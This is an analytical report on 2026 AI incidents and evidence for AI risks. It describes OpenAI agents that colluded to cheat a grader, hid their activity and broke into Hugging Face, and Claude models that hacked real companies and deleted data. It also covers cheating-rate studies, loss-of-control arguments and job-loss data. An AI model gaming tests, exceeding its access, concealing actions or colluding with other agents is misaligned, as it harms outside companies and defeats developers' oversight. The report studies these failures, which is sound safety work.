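In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from one another, as in most of its tests.

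In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. Within a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score without doing the task. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

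The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to also check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

Many agents had the same problem and divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest.

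Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often wrote that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, then carried on. One refused to delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. The agents also tried to hide some of their activity, with limited success.

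The attack on Hugging Face came at the end of a longer episode in which agents had been getting around network restrictions since May and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The investigation has important limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they had six days at OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and confined the inquiry to the week of the attack. The three had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI models, including one that had taken part, to read most of them. Wijk found this AI analysis "very credulous"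 about the agents' own explanations. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but claims about why the agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September it had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

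- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
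- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after re-running the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it had clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also seems to have been luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

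The behaviour was narrower than at OpenAI. Each Claude model worked alone, pursued the exercise it was given, and did not try to hide its actions.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. However, the dangerous situation was rare in those transcripts, and a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for possible signs of internet access. To imitate the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic also built an exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates are more useful than the transcript count because they measure how the models behave when the dangerous situation arises.

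### How often models cheat

Break-ins are an extreme form of a common problem, in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers by May 2026. Some agents had left their test environments, and others had fabricated results.

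The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, in 475 runs each. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models can't be reliably ranked. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks that training methods matter a lot.

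The security company Gray Swan tested newer models and got much more varied results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated in 25 scenarios where they could score well without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

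The numbers depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. That was still the best score, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both rankings could help a company choose between models, but neither gives a rate that the company could expect in its own use.

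Even a 0.8% chance of cheating may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Most of that cheating would be trivial, such as faking a software test result.

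The wide range is encouraging in one respect, because greater intelligence does not seem to make models cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the more intelligent models, yet it is among those that cheat least. Its score suggests that developers can train out much of the cheating, unless the model behaves better because it recognises the tests.

### Three conditions for losing control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), to the Hugging Face breach. The brief treats the breach as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own.

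Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, named three conditions that could lead to loss of human control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), he said that all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

| Evidence | Misaligned goal | Capability | Environment |
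|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes: to pass the test by cheating | Yes: agents entered real companies' systems | Yes: poor isolation and a slow response |
| Anthropic's incidents | In part: an assigned goal, pursued by harmful means | Yes: agents entered real companies' systems | Yes: accidental internet access |
| Gray Swan's tests | Yes, in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Only enough to cheat on a task | Chosen by the testers |

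Bengio's claim holds for the Hugging Face breach. For Anthropic's incidents, it depends on whether misalignment includes using harmful means as well as having unwanted goals. The definition used here includes both, but the distinction matters for the extreme scenario, because a model that recklessly causes harm to complete an exercise has no reason to continue once the exercise ends.

The panel makes the same distinction between mistakes and misalignment in its brief. According to the passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a system that errs through ignorance improves as it becomes more competent, but one with a bad objective gets better at pursuing it. This is the panel's main reason for thinking the problem could get worse with more capable agents.

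Each condition is a matter of degree, and a permanent loss of control would require far more of all three than the agents at OpenAI had. Agents would need a goal that outlasted the test, the capability to keep running when their developer tried to stop them, and surroundings in which no government or company could do anything about it. The OpenAI agents acted as if they wanted to pass a test, used computers that OpenAI controlled, and were inadequately supervised for a few weeks. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and activity soon fell.

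The panel is careful not to predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is. It adds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents, which is true but was equally true before the breach.

### Contrived tests and talk of intentions

The best-developed criticism of this research predates the incidents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written entirely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers took this as evidence of real language. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

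Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Too many claims rest on striking anecdotes, and too few studies have control groups or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. One study of chess, for example, counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model may simply have played badly. (The same study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games looks sounder to them.)

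Critics also object that the stories make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut down will sometimes follow the first instruction. It might be just as inconsistent if given conflicting advice about which of two desserts to recommend, and nobody would treat that as evidence of an existential risk. A different objection to the blackmail scenario is that its designers closed off the other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the 96% rate shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not that it is inclined to.

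These objections apply least to emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues used control groups and never told the model to misbehave. They apply more to the shutdown results. When researchers at Google DeepMind told o3 explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, it stopped interfering. Conflicting instructions therefore explain much of the original result, although Palisade's later tests suggest they don't explain every model's behaviour.

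The incidents of 2026 partly answer the criticism that evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from contrived scenarios. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic designed a story to provoke a break-in, and the companies affected were real. But the circumstances closely resembled the contrived ones. The models had been told to hack something, in Anthropic's case without the usual safeguards, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. Still, developers evidently create such circumstances by accident, and will probably do so again as they hand more work to agents.

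The complaint about language has also continued since the breach. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticises the panel for writing that agents "willingly" took risks for the benefit of the group. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it then forgot its own warning. In their view, a model's written reasoning shows only what text was plausible given its training and the material it was given.

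Anthropic's change of mind partly supports the sceptics. The company admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. But its mistake was to accept an innocent explanation, that the models thought they were in a simulation. When it tested the models' behaviour, the result was more worrying, so distrusting a model's own account doesn't always favour the sceptics.

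Whether the model had anything like an intention makes no difference to the people whose data was deleted, but it matters more for predicting what a model will do. If an agent has a stable goal, its developer should expect it to find other ways to reach that goal when one is blocked. A different prompt might change the agent's behaviour if it is only continuing a pattern of text.

### The breach as a failure of basic security

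Tucker and colleagues also object that OpenAI's carelessness caused the breach. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. It gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach that goal and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model and makes ordinary negligence look like a scientific mystery.

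Good evidence supports this. Axios reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. The UN panel itself says that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Anthropic believes none of its own incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

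Poor security and misalignment can together cause an incident. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic as blaming the break-ins on a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In principle, fixing either the security failure or the alignment issues would have prevented the break-ins.

Anthropic ran different models through the same exercise, which imitated the Mythos 5 incident. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30% as the models changed, which suggests that the behaviour depends partly on the model and not only on the environment. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated.

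Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, because an agent that is good at finding flaws in other people's software will also be good at finding them in the systems that contain it. The forecast is plausible, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents test it very well. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, but staff had seen a warning and let them continue. Anthropic's agents didn't need to escape from anything.

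The two readings are closer on policy than they appear. Tucker and colleagues would hold companies liable for the damage their agents do, a position that doesn't depend on any view about human extinction. The panel also discusses liability but points out that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. Liability therefore suits the ordinary scenario well but can do little about the extreme one, because nobody would be able to claim compensation.

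### Where the two sides part

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Tucker and colleagues see the same events as a company neglecting its security. Cotra and Tucker's group mostly agree about what happened. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, helps show where they disagree.

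Let D be the claim that AI systems built by roughly today's methods would permanently take control once they were capable of it, and let E be the incidents of 2026. Then

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)].

The left side is the odds that the danger is real, given the incidents. The first factor on the right is the odds before the incidents, and the second is how many times more likely the incidents are if the danger is real than if it isn't.

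Suppose two people both start with a 5% probability that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The first person thinks that if the danger were not real, well-trained agents would rarely attack a stranger's systems to pass a test. She judges the incidents three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, so her odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. The second person thinks any capable agent would behave like this if it had an impossible task and a way into someone else's systems, whether or not its successors would ever seize control. He judges the incidents only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so his odds become 1.2 to 19, or about 6%.

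Both have updated correctly. More detail about the agents' messages might not bring them closer, because they disagree about what would happen if the danger weren't real, and nobody can observe that directly. The objection about basic security is in effect an argument for a ratio close to 1.

Initial estimates matter at least as much. Someone who started at 0.1% and accepted the higher ratio would end at 0.3%, while someone who started at 50% would end at 75%. In January 2025, experts' views on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, and incidents like these could leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

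Anthropic's four incidents deserve more weight than a single incident but much less than four independent ones, because they all came from exercises built by one partner, with the same configuration error, and several of the models had similar training. Counting every incident separately would overstate the evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply to about 2.5 and take the second person from 5% to nearly 12%.

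A person who raises her estimate because of the incidents should have been prepared to lower it if they had not happened. Suppose she gave the incidents a 90% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 3. A year without incidents would then have lowered her estimate from 5% to less than 1%. The second person, who gave them chances of 90% and 75%, would have gone down to about 2%. Agents can now break into companies, so an absence of misbehaviour would be more informative than the decades without an intelligence explosion that El Louadi cited. Low cheating rates in newer models should therefore count as some evidence against the danger.

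An experiment would do more to settle the argument if the two people expected different results. They might, for example, disagree about whether agents still pursue a forbidden aim after their task has ended, or after thorough training against cheating. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its incidents, which slightly favours the second person. He would find it harder to explain why OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to help others, though this may still have been a way for agents with the same problem to pass the test.

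### Levels for a break-in and for permanent loss of control

| Scenario | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks its instructions and enters an outside system | 2 | 4 |
| People permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems | 5 | 3 |

A typical break-in belongs at severity level 2. The known break-ins involved stolen credentials, copied data and deleted records, and none caused a reported injury. The Hugging Face breach probably belongs at level 3, which starts at $1 million, because the outside investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing and both companies had to repair their systems. The evidence is at level 4 because the harm has happened and the developers have confirmed it.

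Permanent loss of control is at severity level 5 even if everyone survives, since the severity scale already puts permanent authoritarian rule there. Its evidence score depends on whether the breach counts as a step seen in real use, which is level 3, or as a controlled test, which is level 2. Level 3 fits better because, although the agents were taking part in a test, OpenAI had lost control of the test and the agents were acting on real companies that had not agreed to take part.

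The bird flu research done with Claude stayed at level 2 because it was a step towards an attack only if someone intended one. Loss of control doesn't depend on intent in this way. Agents that leave the environment they were confined to and pursue an aim their developer would have forbidden have escaped control to some extent, whatever the reason.

By the cut-offs used here, this makes loss of control a second catastrophic risk with strong evidence, alongside the regional blackout. This is only a small advance in the evidence, though, because OpenAI's agents evaded control for weeks on computers that the company could switch off. There is no real case of an AI system that kept operating after its developer seriously tried to stop it, and the evidence for that part of the scenario is still the shutdown experiments and argument.

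## Job loss, concentrated power and gradual loss of human influence

Structural risks usually lack the specific date, victim and responsible developer that the breach of Hugging Face had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that they can occur without any single AI system behaving badly. The mildest harm considered here, a shortage of entry-level jobs, shows up in payroll records, though economists disagree about AI's part in it. In the gravest, most people would permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state.

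### Entry-level jobs in the United States

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much language models could take over or speed up a job's tasks.

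Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their old level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in the more exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

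Employment in this age group could also fall without many dismissals, if employers hired fewer replacements as workers aged out of it. The group spans four years and the comparison covers 43 months, so about nine in ten of the workers counted in 2022 had turned 26 by the end. Reduced hiring seems to explain the decline, because young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and these departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

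Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people ask the AI model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task itself, but not in those where it mostly helps a person do it. This is a good reason to suspect that AI contributed to the fall, because higher interest rates or changes in remote work would not obviously divide occupations this way.

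They nevertheless call their results descriptive, partly because exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for education shrinks the difference to about 9 points. The adjusted figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is fairly weak evidence of any difference. Perhaps employers became less willing to hire young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or perhaps AI replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree, which slightly favours the second explanation.

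Timing is another difficulty. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the study, which put the relative decline at 16%. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but reply that exposed occupations were back to roughly where they were before the pandemic by November 2022, so the later fall is not just a return to normal. They also concede that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

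### France, Canada and the rest of Europe

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in French hiring. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference is about 21 percentage points for that age group and 4 points for people over 50. These figures are from Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*.

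The 28% counts people starting jobs, while the American 19% counts people who have them, so the two aren't directly comparable. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the number of permanent contracts ending in the most exposed occupations also fell, by 23% in this age group. When hires and departures both fall, the size of the workforce may change very little. Nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 French firms in the study said they used AI intensively. The trend in hiring young people was worse at these firms than at others, but their total employment was not significantly different. The study measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so it can't show whether AI caused the gap.

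Two Canadian institutions used the same national survey and reached different conclusions. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger drop in the jobs it could more easily replace.

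The Bank of Canada, by contrast, found that unemployed people from exposed occupations have more trouble finding work than they used to. It estimates that the gap in job-finding rates between a fully exposed occupation and one with no exposure grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 in 2025. No real occupation is at either extreme. For two occupations 0.3 apart on the 0-to-1 exposure scale, the gap would have grown from under 1 point to about 4. Both results could be right, because the Bank of Canada studied unemployed people and started from the years before the pandemic, while Statistics Canada studied hiring and started in 2022.

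The starting point matters for programmers too. Hiring rates in Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9% after 2022, but they had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, suggests that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted.

Findings on job loss can also depend on how exposure to AI is measured. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found 14% fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations than in late 2022. Eurofound, a European Union agency, sorted occupations by how much their workers actually use AI and found no disproportionate effect on the young across the EU. Between 2022 and 2025, hiring slowed by about 11% for young people and 13% for those aged 30 to 49.

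### What would have happened without AI

A fraud victim may find out that the voice on the phone was a clone. An applicant who never hears back from an employer doesn't know whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or a better candidate. Economists have the same problem with whole occupations. Most of these studies compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and what they measure is

gap = (AI's effect on exposed jobs − AI's effect on other jobs) + (difference due to everything else).

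In the laboratory trial with novices, random assignment made the differences between groups from other causes close to zero on average. Researchers can't randomly assign accountants to an economy without AI, so changes in accountants' employment may also reflect pandemic over-hiring, tariffs and immigration.

AI's effect on less exposed jobs also complicates the comparison. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and that because of AI ten of them become electricians instead of programmers. Exposed occupations now have 90 workers and the others 110, a gap of 18%, which is almost exactly the American gap, although nobody is out of work. The real figures don't show how many people switched, and total employment in the age group did fall slightly, but the example shows that a large gap can occur with only a small loss of jobs.

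Comparing firms that do and don't use AI wouldn't solve the problem either, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that wants to cut costs might buy AI tools and stop recruiting at the same time, without one causing the other. A large employer could randomly choose which of its offices get the tools first and then compare their recruitment. That would give much better evidence about that employer, but not about jobs lost at its competitors or created at its suppliers. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because adoption by firms is still modest.

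### Who controls the computers

The concentration of AI development is easier to measure than AI's effect on jobs. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a catalogue of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had roughly three quarters of their combined performance and China had 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned much of the rest. These shares are rough because the catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's capacity.

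A few American companies were clearly ahead in the hacking tests described earlier. But in 2025 open-weight models trailed by less than a year on such tasks, so a leading company may not have a particular ability to itself for long.

These figures don't measure abuse of power. A company with a large share of the world's AI chips could still have to obey courts, compete for customers and keep its staff, while one with a smaller share could use it to spy on opponents for a government that no court restrains. Evidence of abuse would have to show that somebody had used control of AI to escape such limits, for example by cutting off a critic's access or helping officials ignore an election result. Concentration makes such abuse easier, but many industries have had a few dominant firms without this leading to dictatorship.

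Some concentration of power may reduce other risks. Limiting the most capable models to trusted researchers, as the former defence official Andrew Weber proposes, would make an engineered pandemic less likely, but it would also give a few companies and officials more control over who can use the technology.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose their influence without a coup or a rogue AI system. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. Employers have to offer wages that workers will accept. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and can fall if too many people refuse to cooperate. Cultures need people to pass ideas on, which puts some limit on how harmful those ideas can be.

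AI could remove this dependence by becoming a cheaper substitute for people. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a ministry that insists on human officials works more slowly than those that use AI. People would still have votes and money, but they would earn less and have less to withhold from firms and governments. The losses could also reinforce one another, since the owners of AI systems could spend their profits on influencing laws and the media. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI, and they regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

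Unlike the loss of control that the Hugging Face breach brought to mind, this scenario could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Training models not to cheat would therefore not prevent it, and might speed it up by making people more willing to trust them with work.

Industrialisation also destroyed occupations and enriched factory owners, and countries responded with labour laws, public schools and pensions. Governments could adapt to AI too, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. But workers won many of the earlier reforms because they could strike and because states needed them as soldiers. If AI takes away that leverage, the precedent gives less reason to expect similar reforms.

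Pensioners are a problem for this otherwise good reply. They do no paid work and can't strike, yet they have plenty of political influence in most democracies, so votes and property can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so they have a reason to protect pensioners. The two sides ultimately disagree about whether rights would last if almost everyone became economically dispensable, and no society has been in that position.

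Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest precedent for widespread job loss to AI, because their governments depend less on taxing wages. Many of them are autocracies, though political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to that. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. If Norway is a guide, institutions that are strong before the money arrives can survive it, which is an argument for strengthening them early.

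*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI development could be interrupted because it depends on the society it is supposed to transform. Mass unemployment could lead voters to block new data centres, or leave too few customers to pay for them. Either might stop the process before it became permanent, although a government that no longer needed its citizens' consent might be able to ignore voters.

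It is also hard to say what would prove the argument wrong. Falling employment would fit it, but so would steady employment, because the process may not have started yet. To be testable, the argument has to predict something before the final outcome. One such prediction is that governments will pay less attention to what workers want as they raise less of their revenue from wages, even if the election rules stay the same. If AI took over a large part of a country's work and policy still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would count against the argument. The labour studies don't provide this evidence because they measure jobs, not political influence. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection.

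### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a different argument about slow catastrophes, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Researchers usually discuss these harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, as ethical or social problems. Together they weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk. She questions the usual picture, in which catastrophe comes only as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed.

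Kulveit and colleagues think the danger comes from AI doing human work well, so the relevant evidence is about jobs. Kasirzadeh thinks it also comes from the damage AI does, so AI-enabled scams and sexual deepfakes are relevant too. If she is right, the extensive evidence for mild harms is partly evidence for the worst outcome. Graver risks would then seem to have weaker evidence at least partly because the beginning and end of one process are treated as separate risks.

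The strength of the mild harms as evidence for an accumulative catastrophe depends on whether they accumulate. The probability of such a catastrophe is the probability that the mild harms occur, multiplied by the probability that they build up to a catastrophe if they do. The first probability is already close to 1, so documenting another 20,000 scams can hardly raise it, and doing so does little to show that the harms will build up.

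Many common harms do not accumulate. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year but have not brought any society close to collapse. Carbon dioxide does accumulate, because much of what a car emits stays in the air long after the journey. Scientists established this by measuring how long the gas remains, which they could not have learned from counting cars.

A simple model shows what the corresponding measurements would be for AI. Let D be the damage that a society is carrying, n the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that it repairs each year. Then

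next year's D = (1 − r)D + n,

and D eventually settles at n/r. If n is 2 and r is 20%, damage levels off at 10. If r is only 5%, it heads towards 40. Suppose that the society collapses when D reaches 30. The first society is safe indefinitely, while the second collapses after about 27 years, although both suffer the same number of new harms each year. Statistics on fraud and deepfakes are evidence about n. They say very little about r, or about whether there is a threshold at all.

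To support her claim, researchers would have to show that some of the damage lasts, perhaps by testing whether and how quickly trust in banks or courts recovers after a wave of AI-enabled fraud. They would also have to show that harms of one kind make others harder to repair. Deepfakes might do this if courts stopped trusting genuine recordings and could no longer convict fraudsters, because n would then rise while r fell. The threshold would be the hardest part to establish, since nobody can find it by experiment and historians disagree about why past societies collapsed.

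*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to make such claims more precise. It separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment from automation, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow, and maps how one could lead to the other. The map is still an argument, but it shows which links need evidence. Even the first effect in this example is missing from the payroll data, which show slower hiring of some young workers but no mass unemployment.

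### Levels for fewer jobs and for lost influence

| Scenario | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs, for each worker affected | 2 | 3 |
| Most people permanently lose influence over the economy and the state | 5 | 1 |

A young person who misses out on a first job might lose tens of thousands of dollars, which is minor (level 2) on the severity scale. Scoring harm per person allows comparison with scams, but it is a poor fit for a structural risk, where the concern is about a whole generation. The German figures show 40,000 fewer young workers in exposed occupations. If AI caused the entire decline and each job paid $30,000, the lost pay would be $1.2 billion a year, which is severe (level 4). The actual loss is probably smaller, because some of the decline may reflect demographic change and some of these people will have found other work.

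The evidence that AI has reduced entry-level jobs is at level 3, not level 4. Employers have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and people use AI for the tasks involved, but nobody has shown that AI caused the decline. The evidence for AI fraud is therefore stronger, even though the labour data are much better.

Permanent loss of human influence is at severity level 5, like permanent authoritarian rule, but its evidence is at level 1, the lowest of the extreme scenarios considered so far. Anyone who accepts Kasirzadeh's account would probably put the evidence at level 3, because slower hiring and concentrated computing power would count as the first steps. It is at level 1 here because a company that hires fewer graduates has not yet reduced anybody's say over the government, whereas an AI agent that breaks out of a test has already escaped some control. Until somebody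 shows that reduced hiring leads to reduced political influence, structural risks fit the inverse relation between severity and evidence better than biological weapons, infrastructure attacks or misalignment do.

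## Why graver risks might have weaker evidence

In four of the five cases, the extreme scenario has weaker evidence than the mildest one, and for biological weapons the two score the same. This may be because the worst harms are mostly imaginary, but the evidence for a real and grave risk could also be weak. Large events are rare, the necessary technology may not exist yet, some worries are hard to study, the people who produce evidence have interests of their own, and some definitions of evidence exclude anything that hasn't happened. These explanations predict different patterns, so the five cases can help to distinguish between them.

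### Rarity

Small harms are more common than large ones, so a short record contains many small ones and few or no large ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents reported in the news from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on each of ten types of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

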